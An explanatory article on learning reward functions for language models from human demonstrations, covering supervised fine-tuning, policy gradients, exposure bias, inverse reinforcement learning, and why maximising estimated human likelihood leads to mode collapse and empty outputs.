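# Reward functions learned from human demonstrations, and how much of the output space they cover

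## What does it mean to learn a reward from what people have written?

Reward learning from demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods that use examples of good behaviour to learn how to score any behaviour. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot or a translation service, the behaviour is text. The examples are prompts paired with outputs that people wrote, such as an article with its summary or a German sentence with its English translation. Each of those outputs is a demonstration. The score is called a reward, and it should be high for good outputs and low for bad ones.

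A simpler way to use demonstrations is to train the model to imitate them. A learned reward can rate outputs that nobody has written, so the model can try its own answers, gradually shift towards those that score well, and perhaps become better than its examples. But the demonstrations do not contain ratings for such outputs, so the ratings have to come from somewhere else.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

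A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary ("learning" might be one token, or it might be "learn" followed by "-ing"). Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by reward, treats writing text as a series of choices. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state with no element of chance, so text is a much more predictable environment than a road or a factory floor. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

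Sun and van der Schaar (2025) give a small example in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is "The color of the sky". The policy picks "is", so the state becomes "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", which completes the output. This example has every part of a standard decision problem except the reward, because nothing in the finished sentence marks it as good the way the result of a Go game marks the winner.

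The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "blue" 0.6, the output "is blue" has probability 0.3.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to imitate, adjusts $\theta$ to make the following loss small, where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average:

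$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

SFT makes each demonstrated token more probable, given the demonstrated tokens before it. For "is blue" the loss is 0.69 + 0.51 = 1.20, and it would reach zero only if the model were certain of both tokens. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and roboticists call it behavioural cloning. Other outputs lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, so the loss does not distinguish a good paraphrase from a string of nonsense.

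A reward function supplies the grading. It gives a number $r_t$ to each action in each state, and the return $R(x,y)$ is the sum of those numbers over the whole output. (Other fields often discount later rewards. Training of language models usually does not, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the thing of value is the complete output.) The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

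$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The expected return $J$ is the average score of the outputs that the model produces. If "is blue" scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the expected return in the toy case is 0.3. The important difference from the SFT loss is in the subscript, since the SFT loss averages over what people wrote.

To raise $J$ one needs to know in which direction to change the parameters, and nobody can add up the scores of all possible outputs to find out. A piece of calculus gets round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and that turns the unmanageable sum into an average that a handful of samples can estimate. The result is the policy gradient:

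$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Training samples text from the model, scores it, and makes its tokens more probable in proportion to the score. In practice, it first subtracts a baseline from the score, such as the average score for that prompt. With a baseline of 0.3, a sampled "is green" that scores 0 gets a weight of −0.3 and becomes less probable, while an "is blue" that scores 1 gets +0.7 and becomes more probable. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action makes the estimated update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

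The SFT update is this same expression with every weight equal to one and with demonstrations in place of the model's samples. The two methods are more similar than their usual presentation suggests. They differ in where the text comes from and whether it has to be scored.

### Whose text the model learns from

Offline training, such as SFT, learns from a fixed set of outputs, while on-policy training, such as the policy gradient above, learns from outputs that the current model has just produced. Offline training takes less compute because the text already exists, and with human demonstrations, every output is at least something a person thought fit to write. On-policy training has to generate new text at every step and needs a reward that works on whatever the model produces.

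The long-standing argument for learning a reward despite that drawback is exposure bias, which *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named. During SFT, the model predicts each token from a prefix (the text up to that point) that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from a prefix that it wrote itself. After one odd word, the prefix may resemble nothing in the training data, which makes the model more likely to produce another odd word, so errors can compound.

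One early remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues gave an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". The human sentence is a reliable guide to the next word only when the preceding words are its own. Ranzato and colleagues instead started with a model trained to imitate human text and gradually switched its training to REINFORCE, the simplest form of the policy gradient, with a reward that measured word overlap with a human reference text.

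Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 bound by Ross and colleagues on the errors that exposure bias can cause. If an imitating policy errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the demonstrator's own states, the number of errors over an output of $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy instead trains on states it reaches itself, with the correct action available at each one, the growth is only $T\epsilon$. For an output of 300 tokens and one error per thousand, that means 90 errors versus 0.3. These are worst-case bounds rather than forecasts. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point to newer theory in which imitation does not get worse with length, provided that training finds the exact minimum of the SFT loss. They add that training a neural network does not guarantee this.

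Experimental results are also mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding at each turn the number listed for a given word in a supplied dictionary. They then altered the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and using a bigger model did not fix this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The experiment isolates the mechanism that exposure bias relies on, in which errors in the context make further errors more likely, but it does not compare SFT with anything else.

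The most recent comparisons mostly use distillation, where the demonstrations come from a stronger "teacher" model instead of people. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports exposure bias in a reasoning model trained this way, which was worse when the teacher's texts were longer. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that offline training on teachers' outputs, when well tuned, recovered the teachers' abilities about as well as on-policy training did. The mismatch exists, but how much it hurts performance seems to depend a good deal on the task and the tuning.

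A teacher model can also supply a next-token target for any prefix the student produces, as *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes. To get the same from human demonstrators, someone would have to write a continuation for every flawed prefix. When the stock of human text is fixed, only a reward can assess the model's own prefixes, and that reward must be learned from the same text.

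### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to learn a reward from examples of behaviour, such as what people have written. It assumes that the behaviour is good and looks for a reward that would make it so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem and gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Unlike imitation, which copies the behaviour directly, IRL produces a reward function, and a policy that maximises this reward should reproduce the behaviour.

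Ng and Russell also identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They called this degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no alternative would have scored higher. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as widely as possible from other behaviour. This is a sensible tie-break, but it is the designer's choice, and nothing in the observations favours it.

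Text makes the difficulty worse. Zeng and colleagues note that IRL in effect treats a demonstration as preferred to every other possible output for that prompt. Taken strictly, this is false, because most prompts have many good answers and the person wrote only one of them. Even if one accepts it, it only ranks the demonstration first and doesn't determine how far below it to place an equally good paraphrase, a slightly clumsy version, a fluent falsehood or a page of repeated commas.

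Other sources of reward do carry some of that information. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply with an apology and a new date. A preference comparison pairs that reply with a rejected one, which advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A learner can tell from the comparison that rudeness should lower the reward, but it can't tell this from the demonstration alone, because the rude reply never appears there. An automatic check provides even more information. One reward scheme that Zeng and colleagues describe for mathematics problems gives 2 points if the final answer matches the correct one, −1.5 if it does not, and −2 if the output contains no readable answer. Such a check gives a defensible score to any output, including gibberish,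 but it exists only for tasks whose answers a program can verify.

Demonstrations show what to do but give no score to anything else. They are also expensive, and Sun and van der Schaar observe that people are generally better at choosing between two answers than at writing a full one. But a good summary or letter shows many qualities at once that would be hard to list or to check with a program.

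Researchers can use such examples to score new text. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, Pang and He (2020) scored outputs by estimating how likely a person would be to write them. Others train a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own outputs. Any such score has to be reliable across the space of outputs, and it is easy to underestimate how large that space is.

### How many outputs there are

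With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^T$ sequences of length $T$. Take a vocabulary of 50,000, which is modest (Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens), and an output of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence:

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

By comparison, a sizeable set of demonstrations might hold 100,000 items. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) used a set of exactly that size, although language models rather than people wrote its outputs. Even 100,000 overstates the coverage, because each prompt in the set typically has only one demonstration, and a new prompt has none.

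Nearly all of the $10^{94}$ sequences are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still numerous. If only two tokens were acceptable at each of the 20 positions, there would be $2^{20}$ outputs, more than a million sensible sentences for one prompt. With ten acceptable tokens at each position, there would be $10^{20}$. The reward given to nonsense also matters. Training by policy gradient moves the model towards the highest-scoring outputs among those it samples, so if the reward happens to be high for some kind of nonsense and the model samples it, training will make the model produce more of it.

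A reward can just as easily be too sparse. If it is zero everywhere except on the demonstrations, a model that writes freely will almost never reproduce one, and scoring zero on every sample gives it no direction in which to improve. Pang and He describe policies that get stuck this way and keep producing gibberish. This is one reason developers normally begin with SFT and add a reward only once the model writes passably.

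A reward function must assign a number to every sequence it is given. Human demonstrations support a high number for only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, which leaves open what number the rest should get.

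## Is the chance that a person would have written it a good measure of quality?

One possible measure of an output's quality is its human likelihood, $p_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)$, which is the probability that a person would have written it in reply to the prompt. Every sequence has a human likelihood, nobody has to list the qualities of good writing to define it, and the demonstrations are samples from the human distribution. Pang and He use human likelihood as a general measure of quality, which they call "perceptual quality", and credit the idea to two earlier papers.

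When Huszár wrote *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015), researchers judged models that generate images or text by looking at some samples to see whether they seemed natural. Huszár wanted each sample to pass a Turing test, so that an observer would take it for a natural response in its context. To express this mathematically, Huszár assumed that people judge an output by how much it surprises them (its negative log-probability under their expectations), and that their expectations match how often things really occur. Under these assumptions, the quality of an output is $\log p_{\text{human}}$.

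There is some evidence that people can accurately judge how common a sentence is. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, had twenty crowdworkers rate how "typical" each of a set of sentences was, from 1 to 5. For sentences from Reddit, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency. But the workers did not rate quality, so the result does not show whether the more typical sentences were better.

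### Recall and precision

Supervised fine-tuning and perceptual quality use the same two distributions in opposite roles:

$$\text{SFT objective: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{human}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \qquad\quad \text{quality objective: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The SFT objective averages over what people write, so a model scores badly if it gives almost no probability to something people write. It is penalized only indirectly for also producing bad text. Pang and He describe this as encouraging high recall. The quality objective averages over what the model writes, so a model scores badly if it produces things people would not write, but it is not penalized for leaving out good answers. This encourages high precision.

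Suppose the sentence "The color of the sky is" has only four possible endings. People write "blue" 60% of the time, "grey" 25%, "black" 14% and "loud" 1%. The table gives both objectives, in natural logarithms, for a wide model, a narrow model, an exact copy of the human distribution and a model that always writes "blue". Higher (less negative) values are better.

| Model | blue | grey | black | loud | SFT objective | Quality objective |
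|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.19 | −1.80 |
| Narrow | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.86 | −0.58 |
| Exact copy | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| Always "blue" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −0.51 |

The wide model scores better than the narrow one on the SFT objective, even though a fifth of its sentences describe the sky as loud. It scores worse on the quality objective than the narrow model, which hardly ever describes the sky as grey.

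### The collapse to the most probable output

The exact copy gets the best possible SFT score but comes only third on quality. The model that always writes "blue" comes first. For a given prompt, $\log p_{\text{human}}$ is a fixed number for each output, and the quality objective averages those numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each output. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the best policy always produces the output a person is most likely to write.

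People who rate outputs one at a time may not notice that the outputs lack variety. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this with a model trained on human-written news headlines. They lowered its sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards the more likely words. The model's quality score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, where 1 means that its headlines are indistinguishable from human ones by their ratings. Its diversity score fell from 0.95 to 0.34, where 1 means no lack of variety.

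Huszár's remedy was to add the entropy of the model, $H(\pi_\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. Entropy is zero for a model that always gives the same output and grows as the model spreads its probability. The sum of the two terms is a familiar quantity with its sign reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{human}})$$

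The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are identical. It is called the reverse KL when the model's distribution comes first. SFT minimises the forward KL, $\text{KL}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which equals the SFT loss minus the entropy of human writing, which training cannot change. In the example, the reverse KL is 0 for the exact copy, 0.41 for the narrow model, 0.46 for the wide one and 0.51 for the model that always writes "blue". Adding each model's entropy to its score moves the "blue" model from first place to last.

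Huszár did not think anyone could train on the reverse KL directly. Computing it requires the value of $p_{\text{human}}$ for whatever the model writes. A set of demonstrations assigns zero probability to any output not in the set, which makes the divergence infinite when the model can write such an output.

The two divergences also lead to different mistakes when a model is too simple to match its target. Minimising the forward KL makes the model cover everything people do but also add things they never do, while minimising the reverse KL makes it reproduce the largest cluster of human behaviour and leave out the rest. For the second mistake, *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that a model which perfectly reproduces just one separate part of the target, with a share $w$ of the total probability, has a reverse KL of exactly $-\log w$. For "blue", that is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$,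 and it would be the same if the missing 40% were a thousand different answers.

Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to language models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the reverse KL for reasoning models that settle on one way of solving a problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, had already argued that the usual intuition holds only for models that cannot fit the target. A sufficiently flexible model can come close to it by minimising either divergence, so the thing to examine is the target itself. Reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* also explains, this amounts to minimising a reverse KL towards a version of the reference model that the reward has tilted. With a penalty of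 strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reward is $\log p_{\text{human}}$, the exponential becomes $p_{\text{human}}^{1/\beta}$. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference model gives all outputs equal probability. In that case, $\beta = 1$ recovers the human distribution, while $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to the tenth power, so "blue" goes from 2.4 times as likely as "grey" to about 6,300 times as likely. If the reference is instead an SFT model that already matches human writing, even $\beta = 1$ squares the human probabilities, because they count once in the reference and again in the reward.

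These figures support GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation, at least for this reward, because the direction of the divergence is the same throughout while the amount of collapse depends on $\beta$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising an average score, and a KL penalty can oppose that pressure but not remove it.

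### With and without the logarithm

Pang and He evaluate an output by summing $\log p_{\text{human}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ over its tokens. They write that reinforcement learning would optimise exactly this metric if one knew the true rewards $r_t = p_{\text{human}}(a_t\mid s_t)$. That is not quite right, because the reward they state is the probability itself, not its logarithm.

Adding up log probabilities can rank outputs differently from adding up plain probabilities. Suppose that the three tokens of one output have human probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and that those of another are all 0.4. The logarithms add up to −4.82 and −2.75, so the second output scores higher. The plain probabilities add up to 1.81 and 1.20, so the first scores higher, even though it contains a token that only one person in a hundred would have used there.

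The sum of the tokens' log probabilities is the log probability of the whole output, so one very unlikely token can make it very low. Summing the probabilities themselves gives partial credit, since a bad token loses at most one point and the model can still earn points on later tokens. However, this sum does not correspond to the probability of the whole output, so adding entropy to it no longer produces the reverse KL to human writing. Each extra token can only lower the sum of log probabilities, whereas it can only raise the sum of probabilities. Pang and He built a practical reward from each version, using estimated probabilities, and presented the sum of probabilities as the one that allows partial credit.

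### Common is not the same as good

The most probable output can also look wrong even when the probabilities are exactly right. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) imagines a program that simulates coin tosses with a tiny bias towards 1. The most probable long sequence is all 1s, but anyone who saw the program print it would suspect a bug. Long texts are a little like this. The most expected one-word answer, such as "Blue", can be perfectly good, but people do not make the most expected choice at every point of a 500-word story.

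Experiments with text gave similar results. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) used several methods to generate text from models trained on human-written stories and news summaries, then had people rate it. Quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell. The best-rated texts had a log-probability close to the average for text sampled from the model, while the worst-rated tended to be more probable than that. But the probabilities were the models' own estimates, so errors in them may explain part of the fall. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that quality drops at both ends of the probability range and that sampling less likely words adds more incoherence than novelty.

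Meister and colleagues propose that human-like text should be about as surprising as human text is on average. This rules out the all-1s sequence when the coin has a clear bias, but it fails for a fair coin, where every sequence of a given length is equally probable. Ten 0s in a row still look less like real tosses than 1100010100 does. Theis's diagnosis is that we have been computing the probability of the output given that the human process produced it, when we want the probability that the human process produced it given the output. The proposed measure is

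$$U(y) = -\log_2 P(y) - K(y)$$

where $P$ is the process in question, $K(y)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints $y$, and a low value means that $y$ is realistic. For 1,000 fair tosses the first term is always 1,000. A very short program can print 1,000 zeros, so their $U$ is close to 1,000, while an ordinary random sequence has no description much shorter than itself and scores near zero. The measure is demanding. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), which builds on Theis's idea for data compression, points out that a realistic sequence must even have a longest run of about the right length, which is roughly ten for 1,000 fair tosses. Unfortunately, no program can compute $K$ in general, so $U$ is an ideal to approximate and cannot serve directly as a reward.

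People's preferences also lean towards the familiar, so asking them which outputs they prefer does not settle the matter. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found this bias in datasets of human preferences. It persists between answers that are equally correct, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) concludes from this that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can keep the bias.

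### When people are wrong

People make mistakes, and a measure based on what they write gives credit to common mistakes. A good reply is that different people tend to make different mistakes. If so, the most probable answer works as a majority vote, and the collapse described above becomes an advantage.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess by training models to predict the next move in games between human players rated no higher than a chosen limit. They prove that, in their idealised setting, a model that imitates its experts exactly can never beat the best of them, since it plays like their average. It may do better by always choosing the most probable move. With a rating limit of 1000 or 1300, models that played this way reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a small number of positions, as one would expect if choosing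 the most probable move mainly removes blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say the likely reason is that these players' moves did not vary enough, and they did find less variety in that dataset. So the reply works only when people make different mistakes. If most people believe a particular myth about the brain, the myth is the most probable answer, and voting makes it even more likely to be chosen. The study also gives no evidence that voting can produce solutions that human experts could not devise.

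### Rare answers

An excellent answer may be one that almost nobody would write. Suppose that one person in a million could prove a certain theorem, and one in ten would reply "I don't know". The proof gets a log-likelihood of −13.8, and "I don't know" gets −2.3. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference distribution can be that of experts instead of people in general. Using experts helps a great deal with the theorem, but somebody has to decide who they are, there will be fewer demonstrations to learn from, and the best answer may be rare even among experts.

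A checker that gave every correct proof the same reward would not fully solve the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, with equal rewards and a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the same ratio of probabilities between a rare correct answer and a common one as the reference model. With human likelihood as the reward, the rare answer becomes even less likely relative to the common one, because its reward is lower.

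Plain answers also have an advantage unrelated to their quality. Human likelihood is the probability of an exact string of words, and a thoughtful reply can be worded in many ways, which divides its probability among them. If 60% of people would give helpful advice, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and 5% would write exactly "I don't know", then each wording of the advice has a probability of 0.06%, and "I don't know" is 83 times as likely as any one of them. Pang and He see a similar risk in open-ended dialogue, where one very common reply could dominate the model's output, and they suggest an additional reward for being specific.

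For many tasks, it may be acceptable for a model to cover only some of the good outputs. Pang and He argue that a translation or a summary usually needs only one good version. Raffel makes the same case in *gans and divergence minimization* for tasks with several good solutions, but warns that the reverse KL gives no control over which one the model produces. Creative writing is an exception because people may want several different outputs for the same prompt.

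The preference for plain answers also affects how much to trust a demonstration. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a news story about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, sacking their president and general manager. The human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", while the model wrote, rather clumsily, that the Bills had sacked him. Raters gave both headlines 4.3, but the model gave the human one an extremely low probability because "front office" is an unusual term for those jobs.

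That headline was the only demonstration for its story. A single demonstration is one draw from everything people might have written, and in the sky example 14% of such draws would be "black". Pang and He therefore give less credit to demonstrations with a lower estimated likelihood. This reduces the influence of odd word choices, but also of demonstrations that are unusual because they are very good.

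## Why does estimated human likelihood fail on most possible outputs?

Nobody knows the true probability that a person would write a given sentence, so in practice we estimate it with a language model trained on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The probability this model gives to an output is the estimated human likelihood, $p_{\text{MLE}}$ (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation). Calculating it takes little compute for any sequence.

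Estimated human likelihood can mislead for two reasons. The model may estimate it badly for outputs unlike the demonstrations. Even a perfect estimate can give its highest score to a terrible output, because the probability of good answers is split among many wordings. More data and better training reduce the first problem but not the second. The two are easy to confuse in practice, since both give bad outputs high scores.

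### Errors that barely change the training loss

The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities of demonstrated outputs. Suppose a model is perfect except that it has taken 1% of the probability of everything people write and given it all to one string of gibberish. Every demonstration becomes 1% less probable, which adds 0.01 to the loss. If a typical good sentence has a probability of one in a million, its loss was already 13.8, so the change is easy to miss. But the gibberish now has a probability of one in a hundred, which makes it 10,000 times as probable as a typical good sentence. A model that simply samples its outputs writes the gibberish once in a hundred times. A policy that training pushes towards the highest score would end up writing it every time. (Reward models learned from other kinds of data can also give gibberish high scores.)

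Such leaks are hard to measure in real text because the true probabilities are unknown. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used an artificial language whose true probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model design, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained other models on a million of its sentences.

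The new models gave too little probability to fresh sentences from the language, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. LeBrun and colleagues followed one model through training, and its error on the training sentences fell to almost nothing after about five passes through the data. The probability missing from fresh sentences had to go to other sequences, and the models tended to overestimate the probability of sentences that the researchers had corrupted to make them ill-formed. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. Human writing is probably harder to fit than this language, which was produced by the same kind of network as most of the learners.

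In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) investigated why translation models give too much probability to empty outputs. A translation model finishes each output with a special end token, so an empty translation is one that starts with the end token. They trained on human translations between English and German and removed every pair with an empty side, so no demonstration started with that token. Their German-to-English model still gave the empty translation a log-probability of about −8.94, or 1 in 7,600. The least probable token in that position got −27.50, so the model was able to nearly rule out a token there.

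Their explanation is that all sentences, long or short, end with the same token. The token is therefore very common in training, and the model gives it some probability even at positions where it never occurred. To test this, they gave each sentence length its own end token. The log-probability of an empty translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of test sentences for which a wide search returned an empty translation fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because both models used label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others, and the new end tokens were exempt from it. Still, the result shows that a detail of the model's design can determine the score of an output that never appeared in the data.

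Some of the error in estimated likelihood arises before training, when the data are sampled. In *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021) built artificial languages with seven tokens and at most ten tokens per sequence, so that they could rank all of the roughly 12 million possible sequences. They compared rankings by counting how far down one they had to go to find all the top sequences of another. When a language mixed regular patterns with arbitrary exceptions, ranking sequences by their frequency in the data was a poor guide to their true ranking, even with 500,000 samples. Training a model on the samples sometimes improved the ranking and sometimes made it worse. Demonstrations of real writing cover a far smaller share of the possible sequences than these samples did.

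### When good answers share their probability

Even a perfect estimate can score an empty output above every good one. In the previous section, "I don't know" scored higher than helpful advice because people can word the advice in many ways, and an empty output has the same advantage. If a sentence involves 20 free choices between two equally good options, such as "big" or "large", each of the $2^{20}$ versions has a probability of about one in a million. If the writer submits nothing once in 10,000 times, the empty output is about 105 times as probable as any particular good sentence, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 outputs are good.

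More generally, suppose there are $N$ equally probable good outputs and one bad output with probability $p$. The bad output is the most probable of all when

$$p > \frac{1-p}{N}$$

With $k$ binary choices, $N = 2^k$, so an empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is more likely than any single good sentence once there are 14 choices. Each further choice halves the probability of every good sentence. For an empty output to stay less likely than those sentences, its probability would have to halve each time too, and there is no reason to expect that it does.

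*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) makes this argument in general form. "MAP" refers to choosing the most probable output, or mode. The paper's more extreme example is a scientific abstract with $2^{100}$ good versions and ten possible bad outputs. If only one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfectly trained model must still rank a bad output first.

Real data contain much more noise than that. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) gives the example of Europarl, a collection of human translations from the European Parliament that developers have often used to train translation systems. In about 0.39% of its 1.9 million German–English pairs, the German side contains text and the English side is empty. Presumably nobody intended an empty translation, but a model fitted to the data learns its accidents too. Since 0.39% is about 1 in $2^8$, the empty output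 is on average more likely than a particular good translation once that translation involves more than eight binary choices. Some of the German texts are as long as 884 characters. A 500-character translation with one binary choice every 25 characters again involves 20 choices, and the empty output would need a probability below one in a million to be less likely than that translation.

Even after deleting the empty pairs from the training data, a model may still assign some probability to empty outputs. Yoshida considers this an error, but an understandable one, because Europarl also contains translations that stop early, such as a German phrase about song lyrics whose English side is only "And". Someone who had seen many of these would not be confident of never seeing an empty one. Deleting the empty pairs also leaves the truncated ones in place, and a one-word translation can become the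 most likely output in the same way. A little noise in the data thus causes a small estimation error, and because probability is spread over many good answers, the bad output can have a higher estimated likelihood than any one of them.

### Looking for the most probable output

These failures matter in practice because a search can often find the most probable output, even among so many. Each added token lowers the probability of a text, so the search can drop any unfinished text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this method on a model trained on human translations from English to German. The model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 test sentences, and almost always empty for sentences longer than 40 tokens.

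Users of such systems had not noticed this because practical systems normally use beam search, a less thorough method that keeps only a few of the most probable unfinished texts at each step. Beam search produced good translations because it failed to find the most probable ones. Keeping ten texts at a time, it never returned an empty translation and scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, while the exact search scored 2.1.

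Stahlberg and Byrne regarded the empty translations as a serious fault of the model. This view has some support, since only 25.8% of the most probable translations were empty with a larger, carefully tuned model. But the counting argument also predicts the pattern with length. Yoshida and colleagues found the same pattern in a Chinese-to-English model, where the probability of an empty translation hardly changed, from about 10 in 100,000 for short sentences to 9 in 100,000 for long ones, while the number of good translations grew enormously.

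Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable answers of larger models to 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Meta model trained on general text but not on following instructions, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The figure was 16% for Alpaca, a version fine-tuned on answers written by another model, and 7.7% for Guanaco, which was fine-tuned mainly on conversations written by people. These models are old, and fine-tuning on complete answers clearly helps, but the prompts that still led to empty answers were generally open-ended. There were also other faults, such as LLaMA's most probable answer often repeating the prompt.

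A comparison between tasks suggests the same thing. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same type of network to translate and to correct grammar. They measured how much human answers to the same input differed by counting the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to their length. Translations differed much more than grammar corrections. Translation results got worse once beam search kept more than about four candidates, while grammar correction results levelled off. The most probable correction held 40% of the total probability on average. The two tasks differ in other ways (most of a corrected sentence is copied from the input), so this is not a controlled test. But a general inability of these networks to learn probabilities would have hurt both tasks.

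If emptiness is a small, separate fault, removing it should leave good outputs. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable translation of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing, the most probable output was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. Nearly all such translations were fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. Fixing the length would not be enough for every model, since LLaMA has other faults.

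### Is the distribution wrong, or only its peak?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected to judging a model by its most probable output. They trained translation models on human translations between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, then compared random samples from the models with human translations of held-out text. The samples were similar to the human translations in length, and mostly in words and word order. Beam search outputs were less similar and usually shorter.

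Empty translations were rare in the samples. Depending on the languages, between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences had at least one empty translation in 1,000 samples, and those sentences had about 1.2 on average. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the distribution was reasonable and that the mistake was searching for its most probable translation. They suggested drawing a set of samples and choosing the one most similar to the others, which would never be an empty one.

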